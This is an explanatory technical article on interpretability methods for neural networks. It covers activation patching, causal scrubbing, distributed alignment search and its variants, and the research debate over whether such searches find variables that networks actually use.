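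Redundancy can also expose mistakes. If a network stores P twice and averages the copies, a researcher who knows about only one copy will get 9.5 in the running example instead of 10. The swap fails, so the researcher learns that the alignment is incomplete.

### Activation patching and causal scrubbing

Many researchers call the same swap activation patching. Geiger and colleagues propose treating this term as a synonym for interchange intervention, but some researchers also use it for ablations, which replace activations with zeros, an average or random noise.

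Activation patching doesn't need a high-level model, because the researcher can measure how far the output moves. In the running example, changing the whole input from (2, 3, 4) to (5, 1, 9) raises the answer by 6, and patching P's site alone raises it by 1. The site therefore carries 1 of the 6, and the rest travels through Z. This measurement can refute the claim that a site has no effect or that it carries the whole effect, but refuting the claim that the site holds X + Y requires a prediction of what the new output should be. Finding a site that carries the whole effect isn't necessarily a discovery, because the network's output always carries the whole effect.

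The choice of pairs matters here too. With source (4, 1, 9), P is 5, the same as in the base, so patching its site changes nothing. A researcher who tried only this pair might conclude that the site plays no role. A related method, path patching, tests a connection between two parts of the network by letting the swapped activations reach some later parts while holding others at their base values.

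Causal scrubbing, developed by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, deliberately uses pairs like (2, 3, 4) and (4, 1, 9). It replaces P's activations only with activations from inputs that have the same value of P. The parts of the network that are irrelevant under the hypothesis receive activations from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still output 9.

If the site stores Y + Z, copying from (4, 1, 9) brings in 10 and the output becomes 12, so the hypothesis fails. If the later layers don't use the site, that swap alone changes nothing, as the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis still fails in this case, because P's real site is now among the parts that receive random activations, which changes the output. Scrubbing is therefore good at catching summaries that leave out something important or treat two values as equivalent when they have different effects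 in the network.

Causal scrubbing is in some ways stricter than an ordinary interchange test. Erik Jenner and co-authors explain that it splits the computation into separate paths from input to output and can give each path its own source inputs, so a single run can mix more inputs. This can make the running time grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. Causal scrubbing is more lenient in other ways. It averages the outputs over all base inputs before comparing them, so an answer that is 2 too high can cancel one that is 2 too low, whereas interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would count both as failures.

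Scrubbing also never sets P to a new value, so it doesn't test whether the output follows P as predicted. It therefore has its own trivial hypothesis, that every detail of the input matters at every step. This hypothesis passes because it allows no replacements, so nothing in the network changes.

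## Searching for variables spread over many neurons

In the two-neuron layer described earlier, P and Z are each spread over both neurons, and for one pair of inputs, copying either neuron or both did not give the predicted output. Over all pairs of single-digit inputs, copying either neuron alone gives the predicted output just over 1% of the time, and copying both gives it 10% of the time. Copying only the amount along the P direction gives it every time. A researcher who tested the neurons one by one would wrongly conclude that the network never computes P.

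Testing groups of neurons doesn't solve this. Two neurons form only three groups, and all three fail here. A layer with 4,096 activations has about 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ groups, too many to test, and the right subspace may not match any of them.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the mismatch is easy to miss. A hand-built network computes "p and q" by rotating its two inputs by 20 degrees, adding the two resulting activations, and outputting "true" if the total is above 1.8. On (false, true), the first neuron is −0.34 and the second is 0.94. On (true, true), the first is 0.60. Copying that 0.60 into the (false, true) run should make the output "true", but the total is only 1.54. This is the only failure among the 16 possible swaps of the first neuron, so the neuron scores 94%. Rotating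 the layer back by 20 degrees raises the score to 100%.

### Distributed alignment search

The same paper introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds the rotation by gradient descent, the method of small, repeated corrections used to train neural networks. DAS works as follows:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of directions, k.
2. Start with a random matrix R that has k orthonormal columns, meaning that each column has length 1 and all are at right angles. Each column is one direction of the subspace.
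3. Pick a base input and a source input, and run the high-level model with the variable swapped to get the predicted answer.
4. Run the network on both inputs. In the base run, replace the activations h_base with h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base), and let the later layers finish.
5. Adjust R slightly so that the network gives the predicted answer a higher probability. Leave the network's own weights alone.
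6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for many pairs, then measure IIA on pairs that played no part in training.

In the two-neuron layer, k is 1 and the search should find P's direction, R = (0.6, 0.8). For the inputs (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 6), step 4 then makes the replacement worked out earlier, which changes P from 4 to 9 and leaves Z unchanged.

One pair of inputs isn't enough to find this direction. For the same two inputs, copying along (−0.33, 0.94) also changes the output from 9 to 14, although that direction mixes P and Z. With (2, 2, 9) as the source instead, P is 4 in both inputs, so the output should stay at 9, but copying along the mixed direction gives 13.6.

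In step 5, DAS normally minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that shrinks as the predicted answer becomes more probable. It can't use IIA because a tiny change to R usually leaves the number of right answers unchanged. Early versions of DAS trained a full rotation matrix, which has 16.8 million entries for 4,096 activations. The implementation in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, learns only the k columns, which takes 32,768 numbers when k = 8.

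Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as an intervention's effect grows, even after the answer has flipped. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines the consequences by comparing learned directions with copying a site's entire state. To a first approximation, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of the state add up to the effect of copying the whole. In the two-neuron layer, copying both neurons raises the output by 6. Copying the second neuron alone raises it by 6.44, because copying the first lowers it by 0.44. A learned direction can likewise have a larger effect than the whole state without isolating the variable any better.

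On a film-review task in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as swapping the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that the direction was trained to match the whole state's effect. Such an excess often doesn't show up in IIA, which measures only which answer scores highest.

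### Comparing two pairs of objects

The first test of DAS on a trained network used hierarchical equality, the task of judging whether two pairs of objects are alike. Geiger and colleagues represented each object as a list of random numbers and trained a small network with three hidden layers, which solved the task perfectly, even for objects it had never seen.

They compared three high-level models, all of which also solve the task. One checks each pair separately and compares the results. Another represents only the check on the first pair and leaves the rest to the final step. The last stores only the identity of the first object. With 16 neurons per layer and eight directions per variable, the scores were:

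| High-level model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks both pairs | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Checks the first pair only | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Stores the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

Scores near 50% are about what guessing would give, since there are two possible answers. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 60% for the model that checks both pairs. The drop after layer 1 would make sense if the network had already begun to combine the two checks, so that neither could be changed separately.

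Each score is the best of three runs on the training pairs, so it measures how well a rotation can fit rather than how well it generalises. The search can also miss the best fit. If swapping the first check alone always works under the top model, it must also work under the middle one, so the gap between 100% and 90% probably comes from the search rather than the network.

A second rotation was trained inside the subspace for the first check to find a part that held the first object's identity. It scored 51%. The subspace therefore seems to hold the result of the comparison, rather than the two objects' identities for a later layer to compare.

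BERT gave the opposite result. The researchers returned to sentence pairs that differ by one word, some of them containing "not", and used a version of BERT that answered all of them correctly. In layer 9, DAS found 256 directions for the relation between the two words and another 256 for the presence of "not", with an IIA of 100%. But the second rotation split the subspace for the relation into one part for each word, with scores of up to 98%. Swapping both words has the same effect as swapping their relation, so the perfect score didn't show that BERT had worked out the relation by layer 9.

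The researchers also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. The search couldn't raise IIA above chance when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large enough layer contains accidental structure that a search can exploit.

### The Alpaca study

DAS needs a value of k, the size of the subspace, before it starts. Trying every size for a layer with 1,024 activations would take 1,024 runs. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which avoids this by learning the size along with the rotation. It orders the rotated directions and trains a boundary between those that take the source's values and those that keep the base's. The boundary starts out blurred, so that directions near it take a mixture of both values and gradient descent can move the boundary.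 The blur shrinks during training, and the final test uses a sharp boundary.

They applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars and 3.50 dollars, and told Alpaca to say yes only if the amount was in the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The study tested four ways of solving the task:

| Intermediate variables | Best IIA | Score with a random rotation |
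|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower limit? | 90% | about 50% |
| Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper one? | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| The range as a single unit | 72% | about 60% |

The first two fit much better, and their high scores were concentrated in a few places. The variables appeared in the middle layers shortly after the amount, and later at the last token before the answer. In successful runs, each variable took up 5–10% of the representation, or roughly 200 to 400 directions.

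A subspace trained on one price range worked equally well on another, with an IIA of 95%. Scores stayed at 83% when the researchers put unrelated text before the instruction or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". These transfer tests also ruled out a false positive. Boundless DAS reached 69% in a randomly initialised model of the same design, about what one would get by always giving the most common answer, but fell to 0% on every transfer test.

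The Alpaca result is good evidence for two yes-or-no variables, but it doesn't show how the network compares 3.50 with 1.30. The network could be combining many heuristics to make that comparison.

DAS can also test a summary made of heuristics. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The larger numeral and the larger unit are both cues, and in this example they favor different answers. For close comparisons of metric lengths, the true difference in size explained only 2% of the variation in the preferences of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, while a simple model based on which answer each cue favored explained 76%. Interventions on subspaces aligned with the differences in numeral and unit shifted the answers as expected.

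### Isolating one attribute

Ordinary DAS rewards a subspace for changing the chosen variable but doesn't always penalise it for changing others. In the adding network, any accidental change to Z shows up in the sum. But when a language model is asked which continent Paris is in, its answer won't show whether the swap also changed the language it associates with Paris.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this problem and a variant of DAS called multi-task DAS, which also trains on questions whose answers the swap should not change. If the subspace holds only the continent, copying it from a sentence about Tokyo into one about Paris should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia" when the question is about the continent. The answer should still be "French" when the question is about the language people speak in Paris. The benchmark averages the success rates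 on these two kinds of test.

With Llama2-7B, multi-task DAS scored 65.6% on new question templates, compared with 57.3% for ordinary DAS and 39.5% for copying the whole state. Intervening on larger subspaces generally changed the target attribute more reliably but disturbed the others more. None of the five supervised methods could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. They may have failed because the network doesn't represent these attributes independently, in which case a high-level model with independent variables for country and language would be wrong.

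Multi-task DAS still requires the researcher to choose the token position, usually the last token of the name. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced HyperDAS, which trains a second transformer to make this choice. The second transformer receives a description such as "the country of a city", reads the activations from both runs, and selects which tokens to copy between. It also adjusts the subspace for each case. On Llama3-8B, HyperDAS scored 84.7% on average, compared with 76.0% for multi-task DAS, but used about 2.4 times as much computation. The researcher still chooses the layer and the subspace size.

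The extra flexibility makes the result harder to interpret. For city names with three tokens, the best version usually read the attribute from the last token of the source name but wrote it to the second-to-last token of the base name. If a variable has a location, we would expect to read and write it there. A version trained to treat the two inputs alike scored only 76.9%, so nearly all of the improvement disappeared. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful search may steer the model instead of uncovering its structure, and added constraints to limit this. Even ordinary DAS can find a subspace that changes the output by a route the network doesn't normally use.

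### Using the network's own answers as targets

DAS trains towards one fixed answer even when several are acceptable. For example, a model might give "America" a higher probability than "the United States" when the question is which country New York is in. Concept DAS instead trains the swapped run to match the network's own probabilities on the source input. *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering* (Bao, 2026) explains why this fails for internal variables.

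Suppose the variable is the position of the right answer. The base question has options A to D and the answer C, while the source question has options E to H and the answer F. F is the second option, so copying the variable from the source should change the base answer to B. But B isn't an option in the source question, so the network gives it very little probability there, which leaves almost no target for training.

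On Gemma-2 2B, Concept DAS reached 95% at its best layer when the variable was the answer letter, close to the 97% for DAS. When the variable was the position, Concept DAS reached 77%, the same as copying the whole state, while DAS reached 93%. Bao originally presented Concept DAS as an improvement on DAS, but discussions with peer reviewers changed Bao's mind. Bao now classes it as a steering method, not a way to locate internal variables.

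Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, avoid the problem by translating answers into positions in a list. The network's preference for F becomes a preference for the second option, which is B in the base question. The researcher writes down the possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, and the network's own probabilities supply the training targets. The method therefore needs neither a high-level model that can run by itself nor hand-matched pairs. With the same amount of data and training, it performs about as well as DAS.

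Whether a subspace is trained on the network's own probabilities or on the correct answers matters when the network makes mistakes. On school science questions, Muratore and Mathis looked at swaps from source questions that Gemma-2 2B had answered wrongly. Swapping the subspace trained on the network's probabilities transferred its actual answer 86% of the time, compared with 72% for the subspace trained on correct answers. Training on correct answers fits the subspace to the task, although the swap is supposed to test the network.

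Their method also shows how little of a high-level model DAS uses. Since IIA compares only final outputs, a table of the algorithm's answers would score as well as the algorithm.

### What the researcher still has to supply

A person still supplies the hypothesis, even if it is only a list of answers and a rule. A failed search doesn't prove that a variable is absent. Wu and colleagues point out that the network might encode it non-linearly, or that the researcher might not have thought of the right high-level model.

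The researcher also has to choose a site or try many. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes training a separate search at every layer and position in its sentence templates. Reporting only the best site's result makes a method look more dependable than it is. For the position variable on Gemma-2 2B, DAS scores 93% at its best layer but averages 77% across layers.

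There is no standard way to choose k. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) uses a single direction. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), which covers addition and subtraction in text and images, compares 16, 22 and 32. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the whole training with different values of k and keeps the best. Some work still uses Boundless DAS instead, such as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026).

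Most of these searches have used models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Muratore and Mathis compare methods on models from Qwen-2.5 0.5B to Llama-3.1 8B. *What's in a Name?* (2026) applies DAS to the newer OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and finds a single direction that strongly affects how much the model relies on parts of drug names to guess what the drugs do. Sasaki and colleagues study models as large as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, though the figures above come from a much smaller one. DAS needs full access to a model, because it reads and overwrites activations and calculates gradients through the later layers.

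Finally, the researcher supplies the input pairs. For its search on Llama-3.1-8B, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses 3,584 pairs for training and 512 for testing. Varied sources seem to matter more than carefully matched pairs. In one experiment by Muratore and Mathis, shuffling which source went with which base lowered the score by at most 1.3 percentage points, while drawing the sources from a less varied set lowered it by 5.6.

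Researchers often keep only prompts that the model answers correctly, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* and *RAVEL* do. This makes the predicted answers easier to define, but it removes the mistakes, where a network built from heuristics is most likely to depart from a tidy algorithm.

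## Subspaces that change the output by the wrong route

DAS searches for a subspace that makes the network give the predicted output, and its training objective depends only on that output, not on how the network produces it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the search can therefore create a variable that the network doesn't use. A trained direction can combine a part that tracks the variable but affects nothing downstream with an unrelated part that could affect the output but normally stays constant. Copying along the combined direction turns differences in the first part into changes in the second, which can then change the output.

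### A three-neuron example

Makelov and colleagues' simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input x, its three hidden neurons hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron tracks the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could change the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. The third carries the number from input to output.

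A base input of 1 gives hidden activations of (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). The direction halfway between the first two neurons is (0.71, 0.71, 0). The component along this direction is 0.71 in the base run and 3.54 in the source run. Replacing the base value with the source value adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (2, 2, 0) to the base activations, which become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

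| What the swap copies | Hidden neurons afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction between the first two neurons | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The high-level model predicts 5, so the combined direction passes, although the neuron that normally carries the number still holds its base value of 1. The direction also passes for every other pair of inputs, so its IIA is 100%. Copying the first two neurons in full has no effect, because that leaves the second neuron at 0.

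### A layer that seemed not to matter

To look for the same problem in a trained model, Makelov and colleagues studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. The model has to finish sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone, the missing last word is "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, write a signal in layers 7 and 8 that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers read this signal and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but the earlier work found that it contributed little.

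Makelov and colleagues trained a DAS direction for the name's position in this MLP, then tested it with new names, objects, places and a new sentence template. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect downstream. They reasoned that if the direction belonged to the model's normal route, removing the part of it that lies in those dimensions should make little difference.

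For comparison, they trained a second direction in the residual stream after layer 8. Every direction in the stream affects something, so here they removed the part that has no effect on three of the heads known to read the signal. Each score is the percentage of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log odds, that the swap removed. A score above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name after the swap, as intended.

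| What the swap copies | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

Without its ineffective part, the MLP direction lost most of its effect, and copying the whole MLP state slightly strengthened the right answer. The score of a 100-dimensional subspace likewise fell from 62% to 17%. The researchers then trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the effect of the swap to the real MLP's output. This direction worked better than the original, which suggests that the effect depends on the layer's position rather than on what the layer has learned.

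They therefore expect such directions in most MLP layers between two communicating parts of a network. The signal passes through the residual stream, so the MLP's activations vary with it even if the MLP does nothing useful with it. The MLP can also write in almost any direction of the stream, so some pattern of its activations will imitate the signal.

A second experiment used 40 pairs of facts that the larger GPT2-XL knew, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, the researchers trained a direction in an MLP layer to make the model answer the first question with the second fact's answer. Swapping values along this direction often worked, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's ineffective part or copied the whole MLP state.

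This may explain why fact editing, which changes a model's answer by slightly altering one layer's weights, works even in layers that don't appear to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues proved that any swap along one direction of an MLP has a matching weight edit, so a successful edit may also rely on a dormant route.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that such directions are common in MLP layers but consider them a normal part of how networks represent things. They argue that the test for an illusion would also reject explanations that everyone accepts. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying with only the second part moves the output from 1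 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the neuron that carries the number loses 80% of its effect.

This differs slightly from the original test, in which Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length 1 before they copy along it. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger, but in this example it removes the loss completely, both for the third neuron and for the suspicious direction. Without rescaling, the suspicious direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the third neuron. With or without rescaling, the test fails to single out the suspicious direction in the example that introduced it.

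Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that, after a suitable rotation of the hidden layer, the suspicious direction becomes the one that carries the number. Calling it suspicious therefore assumes that the original neurons are meaningful units. For a language model, the corresponding assumption is about MLP layers and attention heads, and they defend it by pointing out that the two tend to have different functions.

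Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. The MLP direction that scored 46.7% had an IIA of only 4.2%, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A score based on log odds can be high even when the model's behaviour has hardly changed. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the score is about 50%. In their replication, DAS reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP.

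However, another of their results shows that a component can contribute to a task and still have an IIA of zero. No single attention head in layer 8 scored above 0%, although the layer's combined attention output reached 48%. GPT-2 typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of the log odds reduces this to about 6.5 to 1. That is a large change for one component, but IIA doesn't reflect it because the right name is still favoured. The log-odds score suits this experiment better, and it shows a real effect.

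The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce one fixed answer, so it fits the trivial model and may not work for any other fact. The experiment shows what a search can find when trained on a single pair, but not what it would find with many varied pairs and a separate test set.

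The main objection still holds in the name task, where a trained direction had a sizeable effect on unseen inputs even though most of that effect depended on dimensions that nothing downstream reads. The test based on these dimensions can't by itself prove that a route is wrong, but the contrast with the whole MLP state and the result with random weights support that conclusion. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where both groups found a direction that worked well.

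### Joining two active directions

Searching the residual stream doesn't remove the problem. Sutter and colleagues describe "parasite features", in which a search combines a direction that separates the inputs by some property with an unrelated direction that steers the output. This can happen even when neither direction is ineffective or dormant, as long as the network itself doesn't connect them.

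To demonstrate this, they made up a grammar rule in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". The language model Pythia-1B doesn't follow this rule, but they still found a direction in its residual stream where copying the value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man made plural verbs more likely. The map they used to find the direction was slightly more flexible than a rotation, and rotations alone had a weaker effect.

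The same kind of map also worked for a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously, that Llama-3.1-8B uses a variable for the carried 1 in two-digit addition. With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, swapping in the source's value should remove the carry and change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps worked in a two-dimensional subspace identified with the map, but one direction in it separated sums with a carry from those without, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. By contrast, in a subspace trained on ordinary subject-verb agreement, a single direction could both separate the inputs and change the output.

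Sutter and colleagues then removed the subspace from the model's activations. Llama still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.12% when they removed random two-dimensional subspaces instead. The model hardly needs this subspace to add, although later layers may have made up for some of the loss.

### States the network never produces

The suspicious swap in the three-neuron network produces the state (3, 2, 1), but every real input produces a state of the form (x, 0, x). In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call states outside the natural range divergent and show that swaps easily produce them. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but replacing the second coordinate of the first point with that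 of the second gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues measured three common kinds of intervention, including Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model, and found divergence in all three.

Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation. For example, if the next layer only uses whether a value is positive, an unusually large positive value changes nothing. Divergence is harmful, or "pernicious", if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs.

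One example is a small network that separates two classes, A and B. It has a unit that computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, or 0 if the result is negative. This unit is 0 for both natural states of class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and both of class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Adding the average difference between the classes (A minus B) to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit to 0.5. The network now outputs A, as the researcher intended, but only because of a unit that plays no part in recognising natural class A states.

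A hidden pathway can also have effects that the test misses. In an extended version of the network, a signal from the context normally has to exceed 1 before the network answers C, but after the swap 0.75 is enough. Whether that matters depends on the claim. A researcher who only wants to know whether an internal state can change the output in one context may not care how it does so.

The three-neuron network shows that harmful states may lie closer to natural states than harmless ones do. Copying the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5), which is also a state that no input produces. It lies 2.83 from the nearest natural state, whereas the suspicious swap's result lies 2.45 away.

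Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) tested this in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. They planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every test prompt, so they could switch the pathways off and see which successful interventions depended on them. On a pronoun task, they compared random pairs of successful interventions, one that depended on a planted pathway and one that did not. The one that depended on a pathway was further from natural states only 21–46% of the time.

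This casts doubt on the rule in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers. The library labels a swap pernicious if the new state lies far from natural states and the effect on the output is at least 10% of the original difference. But a faithful swap should also have a large effect, so the rule can label good swaps pernicious and miss bad ones that stay close to natural states.

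After the swap, Liu and Chen instead hold every later neuron within the range it shows on natural inputs with the same answer, then measure how much of the swap's effect disappears. This measure correctly ranked 82–100% of pairs when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but 39–70% in the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

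DAS readily used the planted pathways. When the pathways were visible in individual neurons, 81–100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on them. Liu and Chen built the pathways to be easy to exploit, so this doesn't show how common such pathways are in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on out-of-range activity in individual later neurons. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% for subject-verb agreement, but only when Liu and Chen barred DAS from both the most active directions and the direction it would normally choose.

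### Training swaps to look natural

Grant and colleagues try to prevent divergence by adding a term to the training objective, the counterfactual latent loss. For each swap, they collect natural inputs on which the high-level variables have the values that the swap should produce, and average their activations. In the adding network, copying P = 9 into a run where Z is 5 should give a state like those for (4, 5, 5) and (3, 6, 5). If h_CL is that average and ĥ is the state after the swap, the new objective is

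L = L_DAS + ε × ½(‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − cos(ĥ, h_CL))

L_DAS is the usual penalty for wrong outputs, and ε sets the weight of the new term. The term grows with the distance and the angle between the two states.

For Boundless DAS on the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε reduced divergence without lowering IIA. Grant and colleagues also tried a version that compares only the subspaces assigned to variables, and used it without L_DAS on an artificial task with ten classes. Divergence fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting alignments also worked better on classes left out of training. Across these runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on those classes.

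The loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues warn that it isn't guaranteed to remove hidden pathways. Liu and Chen tried penalizing unusual activity in later layers. In GPT-2 with planted pathways, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on those pathways from nearly all to under 5%. But when they prevented DAS from using the genuine subspace, the penalty didn't stop the false successes.

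### Controls for a trained subspace

Copying the whole state at the same site is a useful control because it involves no training. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as this control, according to Tanyel and Ayvaz. They also found that DAS can change the output at sites where copying the whole state has no significant effect, mostly by changing what later attention layers attend to. A gap between DAS and the control doesn't by itself prove that the route is wrong, but the researcher should explain it.

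Random networks and arbitrary labels test whether the search can fit anything it is given. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a blog post, applies both to BERT on the negation task where the original DAS study reported 100%:

| Condition | IIA |
|---|---|
| Trained BERT, best of three runs | 95% |
| BERT with random weights | 36–39% |
| Predicted answers shuffled | 51% |
| Two variables with random values | 50% |

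Guessing would give 50%, so the search failed on all three controls, as it should. The author also randomised BERT's layers one after another, starting from the output. Randomising the final classifier barely affected IIA, but randomising layers 11, 10 and 9 as well reduced it to 55%. These results are reassuring for this task, though the author tested only obviously wrong high-level models.

The made-up grammar rule is a harder control than shuffled labels. Its labels follow the subject's gender, which the model encodes but doesn't use to choose between "is" and "are". If a search can find a subspace that scores well for this rule, a good score for a plausible rule at the same site is weak evidence that the model uses the plausible rule. Shuffled labels wouldn't reveal this problem, because no direction in the network separates inputs by a random label.

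Comparison with random subspaces of the same size is especially important when the trained subspace is large. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), Boundless DAS assigned the carry in four-digit addition to about half of the 4,096 dimensions in the residual stream. A random subspace of that size would contain, on average, about half of the squared difference between any two states, so copying it might also have a considerable effect.

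That study also kept its test inputs separate. It used 1,024 pairs for training and another 256 to compare three training runs, then fixed the intervention before testing it on 64 new pairs. If the best run were scored on the same pairs used to choose it, it might look good partly by luck. With only 64 test pairs, though, a score of 90% would have a standard error of almost 4 percentage points.

Testing on new inputs mainly detects memorisation. When Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on sentences with only two names, it did much worse on other names. But their suspicious MLP direction kept its effect on new names and a new template, so they also checked how the rest of the network uses a direction. The direction they found in the residual stream had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads were most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.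 Only the heads already known to write the position signal had outputs along the residual-stream direction that depended on the order of the names.

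## Why the alignment map must be restricted

DAS rotates a layer's activations before swapping any of them, and the false successes described so far came from rotations or from maps only slightly more flexible. Causal abstraction itself permits any alignment map, meaning any invertible function that gives a layer new coordinates and assigns each high-level variable its own coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that this freedom makes the test uninformative. If a network solves a task and meets a few other conditions, then every algorithm for that task passes every possible interchange intervention under some map.

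### A map with the answers written into it

Suppose an adding network has a layer in which each of the 1,000 possible triples of single digits produces a different state. We want a map with one coordinate for P = X + Y and one spare coordinate, under which the two-step model passes. To build it, we label each state with the digits of its input and put the label in both coordinates. The state for (1, 3, 5) becomes (135, 135), and the state for (4, 5, 6) becomes (456, 456).

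Copying P's coordinate from the second run into the first gives (456, 135). No input produces this pair, because its two labels differ. We can still work out the two-step model's prediction from the pair. P is 4 + 5 = 9 in the source and Z is 5 in the base, so the output should be 14. An invertible map must turn (456, 135) back into some state of the layer. Nothing so far determines which state, so we choose one from which the network outputs 14.

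We do the same for all 999,000 mismatched pairs, choosing a different state each time. If the network gives whichever answer scores highest, a small enough change to a state doesn't change the answer. Any state that leads to 14 therefore has infinitely many others near it that also do, so we won't run out of states. The two-step model now scores 100%.

A rival algorithm computes Q = Y + Z first and then adds X. With Q in place of P, the pair (456, 135) gives Q = 5 + 6 = 11 and X = 1, so the output should be 12, and we choose a state that leads to 12. The rival also scores 100%, on the same layer of the same network. The two explanations differ only in the 999,000 choices we made. The test requires only that the network can produce each answer from some state. A network that adds using dozens of overlapping heuristics can do that too, so it would pass as a two-step adder.

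The general proof works through the network layer by layer and repeats this construction wherever a high-level variable has its coordinate. It rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, so one could list them one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of text and of digital images. It guarantees that there are enough real numbers to give every state its own label.
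2. No layer loses information about the input. A layer that held only X + Y and Z would give (1, 3, 5) and (2, 2, 5) the same state, and no map could recover X from it.
3. Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output. Swaps can require outputs that the task itself never does. For example, an algorithm that computes X − Y and then adds 2Y + Z may have to output −9 or 36.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Each variable needs its own coordinate, in an earlier layer than the variables that depend on it, and every layer needs a coordinate to spare.
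5. The network solves the task, so it already gives the algorithm's answer when nobody intervenes.

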